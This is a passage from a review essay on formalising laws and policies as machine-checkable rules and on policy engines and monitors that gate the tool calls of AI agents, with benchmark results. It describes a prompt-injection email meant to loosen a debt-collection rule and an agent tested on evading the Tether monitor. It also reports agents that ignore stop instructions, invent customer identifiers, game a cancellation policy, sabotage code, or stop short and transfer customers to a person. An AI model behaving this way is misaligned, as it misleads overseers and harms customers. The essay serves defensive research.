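Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, found a more serious example in the European Union's AI Act. Article 5 bans certain systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, with an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired data and law enforcement. The researchers had language models encode the article, then looked for cases on which the encodings disagreed. One was a system sold to police forces for sorting people by race, which four encodings prohibited and four allowed. Those that allowed it exempted any use in law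 enforcement, while the others also required that the police had acquired the data lawfully. The European Commission and civil-society groups disagree about the same clause.

### How far do people agree?

Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of the Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic. In one phase they worked fully independently. In the next they first agreed on a list of terms and then wrote the rules separately.

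| Agreement between coders | Without shared terms | With shared terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, exact match | 0–10% | 30–56% |
| Terms, same meaning | about 50% | 85% |
| Rules, exact match | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules, same meaning | 3% | 26–53% |

Even with a shared vocabulary, about half or more of the rules had no counterpart with the same meaning. The sample is tiny, and the coders worked on different sections in the two phases, so the shared terms may not explain all of the improvement. The figures also compare individual rules rather than the conclusions a checker would draw from them. For example, "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two, and a checker would reach the same conclusions either way. For compliance, it matters more how often the three encodings would have disagreed about an actual case, which these figures don't measure.

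Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, tested encodings on cases. Fourteen people, some of them lawyers, encoded seven short Italian legal texts and a set of scenarios. On average, about 6 percent of the scenarios contained errors, and most were easy to correct. This is encouraging, but the researchers had selected the fourteen from about thirty people for doing well in a trial. The researchers also acknowledge that the error rate would have been higher if different people had encoded the laws and the scenarios.

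Encoding took an average of 4 seconds per character, or about two hours for a page of 1,800 characters. Times ranged from 1.8 to 5.9 seconds per character, or 54 minutes to just under three hours a page. (The paper gives the upper limit as 3 hours 57 minutes, apparently an arithmetic error.) People who rated their own legal expertise higher were only slightly faster. The average fits Horner and colleagues' anecdotal figure of four to five pages a day for an experienced coder, a pace they say carries a serious risk of burnout.

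Cristani and colleagues estimate that encoding the Italian Criminal Code at this pace would take 485 hours. Finding and encoding realistic test cases would take another 1,940 hours and running the tests 388, for a total of 2,813. Writing the rules would be only about a sixth of the work, so a tool that just sped up that step would leave most of the hours unchanged.

### Language models as encoders

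Horner and colleagues tested eight language models on turning part of the complaints chapter of Australia's telecommunications code into machine-readable rules. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the two newest, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which date from April 2025. DeepSeek-R1 first divided the text into short passages. The researchers then prompted each model to define the terms in each passage, work out its if-then structure, identify obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and write the rules. The prompt included three worked examples.

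The researchers scored the results with six yes-or-no questions:

1. Do the rules cover everything in the passage?
2. Is the rule syntactically valid?
3. Does it have the right meaning?
4. Does it correctly distinguish obligations, permissions and prohibitions?
5. Are its conditions appropriate?
6. Are its terms clearly named, and the same as in other rules where they should be?

A "no" to the first question halved the passage's score. On the remaining questions, a rule that failed one automatically failed all the later ones.

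They also compared the output with 52 rules written by experts. The best result came from GPT-4o fine-tuned on 44 passages from other parts of the code. It wrote 45 rules, of which 36 fully matched an expert rule, giving a precision of 80 percent (36/45) and a recall of 69 percent (36/52). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.74. Without fine-tuning, o4-mini reached 0.73 when it received all the passages at once.

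The score is too harsh in some respects. Models often wrote six rules where the experts had written three, and the extra rules counted as errors even if they were correct. The code also contains a duty towards customers who ask for urgent treatment, which some models encoded but the expert rules leave out. But the test was too easy in another respect, because it left out the superiority relation, which sets which of two conflicting rules prevails. A company that used these rules would have to add every ranking by hand.

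The models rarely confused obligations with permissions, but they were much worse at using terms consistently. The experts used a single term, resolvable15Days, wherever the code refers to resolving a complaint within 15 days, while the models invented variants such as resolveIn15Days and resolvedBy15Days. A reasoner treats these as unrelated facts, so a rule that establishes one will never trigger a rule that depends on another. When given a list of earlier terms, the models reused more of them, but often in the wrong places.

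Cross-references failed for the same reason. For example, one exception to the code's ban on closing complaints applies if the company has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a term for "complied with clause 8.2.1(c)" but never used it when they encoded that clause, so the exception could never take effect.

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, distinguish choosing a vocabulary from translating sentences into logic, and argue that mixing the two makes studies hard to compare. The results above support this distinction. When Horner and colleagues gave the two jobs to separate models, most errors came from the choice of terms. The human coders also agreed far more often once they had a common list of terms.

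### Do newer models do better?

An often-quoted figure on this subject is too old to show much about the models of late 2026. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck for safe agents because only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into a planning language were semantically correct on one benchmark. The lower figure matches GPT-4o's result in *Planetarium* (2024), which tested models on translating descriptions of simple puzzles, such as stacking blocks. GPT-4o's output looked valid in 94.4 percent of cases but was correct in only 24.8 percent, so whether an encoding runs is a poor test of whether it is correct. The survey gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest possible rating for certainty.

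Newer models can be almost perfect when the text leaves little to interpret. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models translate United States tax forms and their instructions into programs, with one function for each box on the form. They then tested the programs on tax returns that accountants had prepared independently. The table shows the share of 2025 returns with every box correct:

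| Model | One attempt | After general debugging | After box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

Both kinds of repair use a separate set of example returns to find errors. They help most when the first attempt is poor, but they can also introduce errors. On the 2024 forms, GPT-6 got every return right at the first attempt, but only 86.3 percent were correct after general debugging.

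Encoding the rules also worked much better than asking a model to fill in the returns directly. GPT-6 did this correctly in 66 percent of cases, even with web search. But Han and colleagues chose tax forms because they are written for ordinary taxpayers and need much less interpretation than a statute. The task was also to calculate amounts, so it did not involve violations or competing permissions.

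The European study by Vernie and Grabmair is closer to the problem of encoding N2. Nine models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each encoded ten provisions of EU law as a tree of conditions. This gave 304 pairs of encodings with enough in common to compare. In about half of them, the two encodings gave different answers in at least one possible case. Pairs that shared more structure did not disagree less.

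The models would not necessarily disagree about half of all real cases, because some of the differences involve very unusual facts. They also had only the article, without the definitions, guidelines and court decisions a lawyer would consult. Still, their encodings were not interchangeable, even though these models were far more capable than those in the telecommunications study.

### From an agent's instructions to Cedar policies

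Companies usually describe what an agent may do in its prompt and in internal documents. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate such texts into Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for deciding whether to allow a request. N2 with its fraud exception might look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"ReferToCollector", resource)
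when   { resource.disputed && resource.complaintOpen }
unless { resource.fraudSuspected };
```

In Cedar, a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, so an exception to a prohibition has to be written into the "forbid" rule itself. In defeasible logic, the exception could be a separate rule that ranks above the prohibition.

The translation runs in a loop:

1. A program reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and lists the actions and data that policies can refer to.
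2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, writes a set of policies.
3. A "hard critic" uses Cedar's own software to find syntax errors, references to things that are not on the list, contradictions, and rules that can never have an effect.
4. A "soft critic", another language model, judges whether the policies match the original text.
5. The generator receives the criticism and tries again.

Mondl and colleagues describe the results as formally verified, but the verification covers only what the hard critic checks. A policy that covers referrals but omits reminders would pass that check. The soft critic has to judge whether the policy captures what the company meant, and it offers no guarantee.

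Mondl and colleagues tested their pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. Other researchers had earlier written a safety policy of 88 rules for it and turned 23 of them into code by hand. Mondl and colleagues report that their pipeline covers substantially more of the policy, but they do not give a total. In their log of blocked actions, 15 Cedar rules derived from the policy text blocked at least one action, as did 14 that Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed from the earlier researchers' code. The log can't be used to measure coverage, since a correct rule may never have had anything to block.

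The main results measure how often the policies blocked an agent, which is a poor measure of accuracy. On the benchmark's ordinary tasks, where nobody was trying to mislead the agent, the policies blocked 94 to 100 percent of the runs in which it tried to change a record. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. The agents may have ignored both requirements, or the encoding may have been stricter than the policy's writers intended, and the blocking rate does not show which. The study also did not measure how much useful work the agents could still do.

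Cedar also limits what the pipeline can encode, because it evaluates one request at a time and keeps no record of earlier ones. It can handle N2 if the billing system supplies the complaint's status with each request. It cannot handle N1, because N1 forbids no action.

### Does a correct encoding exist?

Horner and colleagues point out that every encoding is an interpretation, and that only the courts can give an authoritative one. Courts interpret only provisions that someone has disputed, and only as far as the case requires. Most clauses therefore have no official interpretation to compare an encoding with. An F1 score of 0.74 measures agreement with one group of experts, and a model that scored 1 would also have reproduced their mistakes.

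Experts also disagree about particular cases. In one scenario from Cristani and colleagues, Mario poisons Alberto after years of abuse. The encoded rules lead to life imprisonment, but the legal experts reached contradictory conclusions, and one argued that the abuse amounted to provocation, which can reduce a sentence.

Some encodings are still plainly wrong. EU consumer law protects people against unfair contract terms that they had no chance to negotiate. A company that claims it negotiated a term has to prove it. The model Kimi K2.5 encoded this burden of proof as an extra condition, so customers were protected only if the company had drafted the term in advance and also failed to prove negotiation. In one test case, a gym manager improvised a clause limiting the gym's liability for injuries. Kimi's encoding classified the clause as fair because nobody had drafted it in advance, even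 though the customer could not influence it.

A company's own policies are easier to encode accurately, because the encoder can ask the company what they mean. If the encoder doesn't know whether N3 gives a customer 20 dollars for each late acknowledgement or only once per complaint, the company can decide and correct the text. N1 and N2 come from outside the company. The company can ask the regulator about them, but a court might later disagree with the regulator.

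### Review, testing and parallel encodings

*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows why people still need to review AI-written rules. One AI agent wrote scenarios and rules for articles of the EU's data-protection law, and four others scored them. Human reviewers selected 120 of the clearest samples from the 400 that passed and still found serious errors among them.

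In one example, an employer hires a medical provider to examine its machine operators. The provider may process their health data under an exception for occupational medicine. The encoding treated the whole programme as a single activity, so it also allowed the employer's personnel department to store details such as anxiety scores and medication. The rules were logically consistent, but they left out who was processing the data and for what purpose. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many of the 120 samples were wrong, so the study shows what kinds of errors get through but not how common they are.

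Legal experts need to validate the formulas but are unlikely to know the notation, as Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos explain. One way round this is to show them concrete cases. Vernie and Grabmair use a solver to find the smallest set of facts on which two encodings disagree, and a language model to turn those facts into a short story. For N2, the question might be: "Ana has disputed a bill, and the company sends her the usual overdue notice. Has it taken a debt-collection step?" A lawyer can answer this without reading any logic. However, a correct answer in one case is only weak evidence about the rest of the encoding, and the story may misstate the facts the solver found.

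Tests with known answers can cover many more cases, but they also leave gaps. The accountants' returns exercised only about 73 percent of the branches in the tax programs, so errors could remain in the rest. Where a trusted encoding already exists, a proof can compare a new encoding with it on every input. Han and colleagues used Claude Code to compare 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with human-written versions. Claude Code proved that 43 were equivalent and, for each of the other seven, found an input on which the two versions gave different results. Six of the differences came from errors by the model. The seventh came from an error in the human version, which used $400,000 for widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

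When a clause like N2 has no trusted encoding to compare against, a company can commission several encodings and examine the cases where they differ. This method misses mistakes that all the encodings share. For example, encodings by two models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, both treated a contract term as not negotiated only if the company had drafted it in advance, so comparing them would not have exposed this assumption.

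When the encodings differ and no court has ruled, the company has to choose between them, and it can reasonably do so by comparing the harm each possible error would do. The wide reading of N2 delays Ana's reminder by a few days, while under the narrow one the company may be breaking the code every time it sends a reminder about a disputed bill. The company should probably use the wide reading until the regulator or a court says otherwise, and record that it chose this reading.

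## How well does this work for agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model acts through tools. The model writes a call such as `refer_to_collector(bill 17)`, and a program executes it and returns the result to the model as text. A company cannot verify in advance which calls the model will write, but each one passes through software that the company controls. A policy engine can be placed there, between the agent and its tools, where it reads the name and arguments of each proposed call and allows or blocks it. Many engines also record earlier calls and their results.

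### One call through a policy engine

The Cedar version of N2 worked because the billing system supplied the complaint's status with each request. If it doesn't, the engine has to find the status among the agent's earlier calls. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write rules for this purpose. One of them lets an airline's agent cancel a reservation only after a check has confirmed that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. A similar rule for N2 would be:

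```
for every   c  : Refer
there is    c' : CheckComplaints    earlier than c,
                                    about the same bill,
                                    with the result "none open"
```

Suppose Ana has disputed bill 17 and the agent notices that it is overdue:

| Step | Proposed call | What the engine finds in the record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up bill 17 | no rule applies | allow |
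| 2 | refer bill 17 | no earlier check for complaints | block |
| 3 | check complaints about bill 17 | no rule applies | allow; the result is "one open" |
| 4 | refer bill 17 | a check, but with the wrong result | block |
| 5 | email Ana about her complaint | no rule applies | allow |

At step 2, the engine adds the proposed call to a copy of the record, tests the rule, and finds a violation before anything reaches the debt collector. It returns the reason to the agent, which can then make the missing check. At step 4, the agent has no lawful way to refer the bill, so it must do something else.

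The rule accepts an out-of-date check. If the agent had checked on Monday and Ana had complained on Tuesday, Monday's result would still permit a referral on Wednesday. The company should make the engine repeat the check just before each referral.

### Rules about single calls

The simplest engines evaluate a rule whenever the agent proposes a particular action. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a condition and a response. N2 might become:

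```
rule @inspect_referral
trigger ReferToCollector
check   !no_open_complaint
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Here AgentSpec responds by asking a person. It can also stop the agent, have the model re-examine its plan, or carry out a different action. In tests, it prevented over 90 percent of unsafe code executions, every hazardous action in ten categories of household-robot tasks, and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios. The overhead was a few milliseconds.

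*Progent* (2025) restricts each tool to the calls that the user's task requires. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Progent's rules allow or forbid a call under stated conditions and can specify a fallback if the engine blocks it. A language model can also write the rules for each request and update them as results arrive. This is convenient, but an attacker may hide instructions in a result. Progent uses one prompt to decide whether an update is needed and another to write it, so the attacker has to deceive the model twice. The defence still depends on the model recognising the attack. For example, an email to the complaints agent might falsely say that the ombudsman had closed the case, leading the model to loosen the rule on debt collection.

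### Rules about the whole run

Some violations involve several calls that each look harmless. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes video for a self-driving car. It estimates the camera's motion and uses the estimate to find moving objects, but skips a required check of the estimate. The final output has the right format and passes its own check, even though it depends on the unchecked estimate.

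VIGIL converts the run into a list of events with named arguments and results. Its rules can forbid an event, require one event before or after another, or require that two events concern the same value. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, compares each rule with the recorded facts. If they conflict, the solver identifies the call responsible.

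Li and colleagues tested the system on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 violated a policy:

| System | Violations detected (of 72) | Compliant runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Language model judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |

The researchers chose these runs to test the kind of policies VIGIL was built for. The systems' scores were much closer on AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to reveal a violation. VIGIL's combined score for precision and recall was 94.2 percent, and AgentSpec's was 91.9.

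VIGIL's mistakes resemble those of older monitors. It missed a violation inside a script because the script's steps never appeared as tool calls. It also flagged a harmless change to one calendar entry, because the model that translated the policy had dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes. In a separate study of 216 runs with published agent "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which 34 were real violations. In one of these, an agent under instructions to stop if a program was missing or out of date carried on after the version check failed.

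VIGIL added an average of 4.38 seconds per run. Translating the policy took 4.05 of those seconds, and a company could avoid that delay by reusing the translation. The evaluation measured detection in recorded runs, so it does not show how many tasks an agent would finish after VIGIL blocked it.

### Rules about where data came from

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, follow influence from one event to the next, including between agents. Their system, FORGE, uses Datalog, a database language in which a rule can refer to itself. For example, the telephone company could require a person's approval for any large refund that a customer's email had influenced:

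```
fromCustomer(E) :- customerEmail(E).
fromCustomer(E) :- dependsOn(E, F), fromCustomer(F).
deny(A)         :- largeRefund(A), fromCustomer(A), not approved(A).
```

The second line applies repeatedly, so the rule still works if one agent summarises the email and another reads only the summary. FORGE guarantees that no action forbidden by the policy takes place, provided that every relevant action passes through the engine and the recorded facts are accurate.

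The record deliberately overstates influence, because it counts each message a model writes as depending on everything in the model's context. In a complaints department, almost every action would therefore count as influenced by a customer, and a rule that blocked all such actions would stop the department's work.

The tests on AgentDojo show how much the choice of rule matters. All three configurations below used GPT-4o and repeated the user's request after each batch of results as a basic defence:

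| Policy | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| no important action after reading untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| check the origin of each action and its arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The two policies stopped nearly the same number of attacks, but the broader one cost far more completed work.

On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, FORGE raised the average success rate of three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on retail tasks. The airline gain came from the 33 of 150 combinations of task and model in which the engine blocked something, where success rose by 31.1 percentage points. A block often stopped a mistake that would have ruined the task, and the agent used the explanation to try again. Gemini's success rate on airline tasks, however,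 fell from 82.5 to 81 percent.

The median check took less than a millisecond. Average running time on τ²-bench rose by less than 7 percent and cost by less than 4 percent. In a medical system with several agents, FORGE blocked 40 attempts to read a database without approval. The agents had to request approval and retry, which increased the average run from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, but they still reached the correct answer in all 15 trials.

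### Checking what a command really does

A coding agent may have only one tool, a command line, and a command's effects can be hard to predict from its text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. Its engine infers from the operating system's records which files the command read, changed or tried to send. If the policy permits all of this, the engine applies the changes and releases the requests.

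Tether also attaches labels to data. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows only the first, because the copying gave the report file the inventory's "sensitive" label.

The policy language is part of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their policy for runs of any length, such as that secret data never enters the agent's context. The proofs do not cover the step that infers a command's effects, which the researchers tested with random workflows and with an agent told to evade the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts against an early version and in none against the third.

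On recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 percent. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model to review commands, caught 91.6 percent of the attacks and stopped 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy, Auto Mode stopped only 3.5 percent of the harmless runs but caught slightly fewer attacks.

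The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether can model every action, which excludes those with background processes or database queries. The researchers also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so the test does not show how well a new policy would do before such refinement. By their count, 28.2 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other can be judged only by inspecting content. For example, an agent that sabotages code in a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about data flow, and neither would a complaints agent that acknowledged Ana's email with false information.

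Sistla and colleagues say that their method of recording system activity slowed the experiments considerably, but they give no figure for the delay.

### Verifying a plan and then watching it

The engines above leave the agent to find its own way after a block. Soteria, the system by He and colleagues, gives it a plan that has already passed a check:

1. The language model writes a plan as a small program with branches, often by combining ready-made procedures.
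2. A verifier checks that each call has what it needs, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy.
3. If the plan fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to eight times.
4. The agent works through the plan, while a monitor checks each call against the same policy.
5. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent consults the remaining steps of the plan.

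A plan that looked up Ana's bill and went straight to the debt collector would fail at the second step. The model would have to add the complaints check and a branch that ends without a referral. The monitor is still necessary because the agent can depart from the plan, and if no plan passes in time, it uses the best one available.

He and colleagues ran 207 tasks with four models: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and other tools. They counted a task as successful only if the agent completed it without violating the policy. The table compares Soteria with the best of four alternatives, which were an unguarded agent, AgentSpec and two other monitors:

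| Model | Airline: best alternative / Soteria | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% / 60.0% | 20.2% / 35.1% | 2.3% / 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% / 62.0% | 38.6% / 45.6% | 2.3% / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% / 70.0% | 31.6% / 56.1% | 4.7% / 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% / 88.0% | 46.5% / 90.4% | 11.6% / 18.6% |

On average, Soteria succeeded 1.7 times as often as the best alternative, and none of its runs contained a violation.

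The absence of violations shows that the monitor works, but not that the rules capture the written policies, because the monitor blocked calls using the same 98 formal rules that the researchers used to count violations. The researchers also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

The size of the gain in success is uncertain. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and AgentSpec 48 percent, with overlapping margins of error. These runs allowed only three planning retries, to save money. On the τ²-bench tasks, Soteria cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as an unguarded agent because it made a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, it was cheaper than the unguarded agent with all four models.

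### The "verifier tax"

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict all this. It reports that a checker intercepted up to 94 percent of non-compliant actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and without a violation. Dantas and colleagues call this relationship the most consequential empirical finding in their survey, but note that it rests on a single, unreplicated study.

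It is easy to conclude that the checker caused the failures. But the agents did just as badly without it:

| Model and tasks | Completed: no checker / checker | Completed without a violation: no checker / checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 23.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 21.5% | 0.0% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 25.3% | 0.7% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 2.9% |

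These are small open models, far behind the best of 2026. The checker was the same model as the agent, with a different prompt. It had the policy but no program to enforce it. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway.

That last rule took effect in only 28 of 1,980 checked runs, so it explains little. The checker must have let most of the violations through without flagging them. The 94 percent figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where nearly every task it completed still contained a violation. In most of these violations, the agent invented details. When a customer declined to give identifying information, for instance, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted it. A model reading the conversation can easily miss this, but a rule about the origin of data would require each identifier to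 come from the customer or an earlier result. Sah and colleagues recommend such a rule.

Their evidence on token use is stronger. The checked agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Their evidence on recovery is limited in places. For example, the near-zero rate at which GPT-OSS-20B recovered from safety rejections on retail tasks is based on three cases.

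### Evaluators that disagree

The studies also measure success in different ways. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, applied four methods to the same 2,160 runs on τ²-bench:

- the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one
- a language model that reads the conversation
- the same model with the policy document
- a simple program that checks whether the agent changed the database when the task called for no change

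The language model gave the same verdict twice on 98.2 percent of runs, but its verdicts matched the benchmark on only 56.2 percent. In one run, the agent broke the policy by cancelling a reservation, but the conversation ended politely and the model passed the run.

Two people labelled 120 of the runs by hand and confirmed 11 forbidden changes. The language model missed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it could read. A stronger model missed 6. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also marked most of the correct runs as failures. The simple program caught all 11 too.

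A company cannot use that program as is, because it relies on the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change is allowed. It would also miss a change to the wrong reservation if the task called for changing a different one.

The benchmark's scoring can also miss policy violations, as He and colleagues show with an agent that upgraded a ticket to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. The policy did not permit this workaround, but the benchmark gave the agent full credit. The complaints process had the same problem, because the final state is the same whether a bill is referred just before the complaint is closed or just after.

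Im also tested three safeguards, which checked the evidence before a change, had the agent correct a rejected change, or handed the case to a person. Without them, 11.1 percent of runs contained a forbidden change, and adding them made no significant difference. In the runs Im traced, the safeguards relied on a summary that omitted the order's status and the customer's authentication, so they rejected valid requests. This explains the wrongful refusals better than the forbidden changes that still got through. The retail tasks also left little room for improvement, because only 0.8 percent of those runs contained a forbidden change without the safeguards.

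### Can the results be reconciled?

These results conflict less than they appear to. The checks that failed lacked information they needed. Im's safeguards had an incomplete summary, and Sah and colleagues' checker could not reliably trace an identifier. By contrast, FORGE and Soteria apply fixed rules to recorded calls, arguments and results.

Whether blocking hurts performance also depends on the policy. The best evidence is FORGE's tests on AgentDojo, where ordinary task completion varied between 33.2 and 62.5 percent across policies, with the same agent, tasks and engine.

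Part of Soteria's large advantage probably comes from weak baselines. Without any guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5 percent of the retail tasks in He and colleagues' experiments, even counting runs with violations. The older Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.4 percent in Palumbo and colleagues' experiments. He and colleagues ran their models at low reasoning effort, which may account for some of the gap. In many of the failures, Opus 4.6 gathered all the information and then transferred the customer to a person instead of making the change. A plan that specifies the next step helps an agent that stops short in this way much more than one that already completes most tasks. With their respective guards, the two models completed similar shares of the tasks, 90.4 and 89 percent.

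It is harder to tell how much a recovery path contributes. When He and colleagues added the monitor to an agent that already had verified plans, Gemini's success on the airline tasks rose from 38 to 62 percent. The share of tasks it completed, safely or not, stayed at 62 percent, so blocking turned unsafe completions into safe ones without reducing the total. But they never tested the monitor without a plan, so we don't know how much the plan contributed. FORGE achieved its gains with an explanation of each block and no plan. Sah and colleagues' checker also explained its rejections, but it was used with much weaker models and had little success. A useful experiment would give the same agent the same rules and vary only what it receives after a block: a bare refusal, a reason, or a verified next step.

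### Permission is easier than obligation

Most of these systems are built to check only whether the agent may make a given call now. That works for N2 but not for N1, because the agent violates N1 by making no call at all.

| System | What a rule can depend on | Effect | Duties to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | the proposed action and programmed conditions | stop, ask, re-examine or run another action | can start an action when an event triggers it |
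| Progent | the call and its arguments | allow or forbid, with a fallback | none |
| VIGIL | order and values across the run | report a violation, so that the surrounding software can block the call | judged when the run ends |
| FORGE | origin of data across agents | allow or deny | none |
| Tether | labels on files, hosts and the agent's context | allow or deny | none |
| Soteria | order and data flow across the run | block | checked in the plan and when the run ends |

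VIGIL and Soteria can express the basic form of N1, that an acknowledgement must follow each complaint. For example, one of Soteria's rules requires an agent that writes a file to read it back afterwards. But neither system's rules measure the deadline in working days. VIGIL can limit the number of events before a response, but two events may be a second or a month apart. Checking at the end of a run also works poorly, because the check comes two days too early if the agent handles Monday's email in a five-minute run, and may never happen if the agent runs continuously.

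None of the six represents compensation as something owed because of a violation. A programmer could have AgentSpec pay Ana 20 dollars when some condition holds, but the engine would treat the payment like any other action. In VIGIL, the company could require "an acknowledgement or a credit" after each complaint, but then a run in which the agent was late and paid the credit would count as fully compliant. This is the same mistake as writing N3 as an exception to N1.

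Sanctions are also missing. A blocked call delays the agent, but no rule requires a fine, a loss of rights or a report for the attempt. Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms do remove language-model agents that break norms, but they rely on reports from other agents rather than on a formal record of each agent's obligations.

The telephone company could fill these gaps by connecting two systems. The policy engine would enforce N2. It would also send its record of calls, along with clock ticks and the mail server's arrival times, to a reasoner such as T-NORM, which would apply N1 and N3. None of the six evaluations tested this combination.
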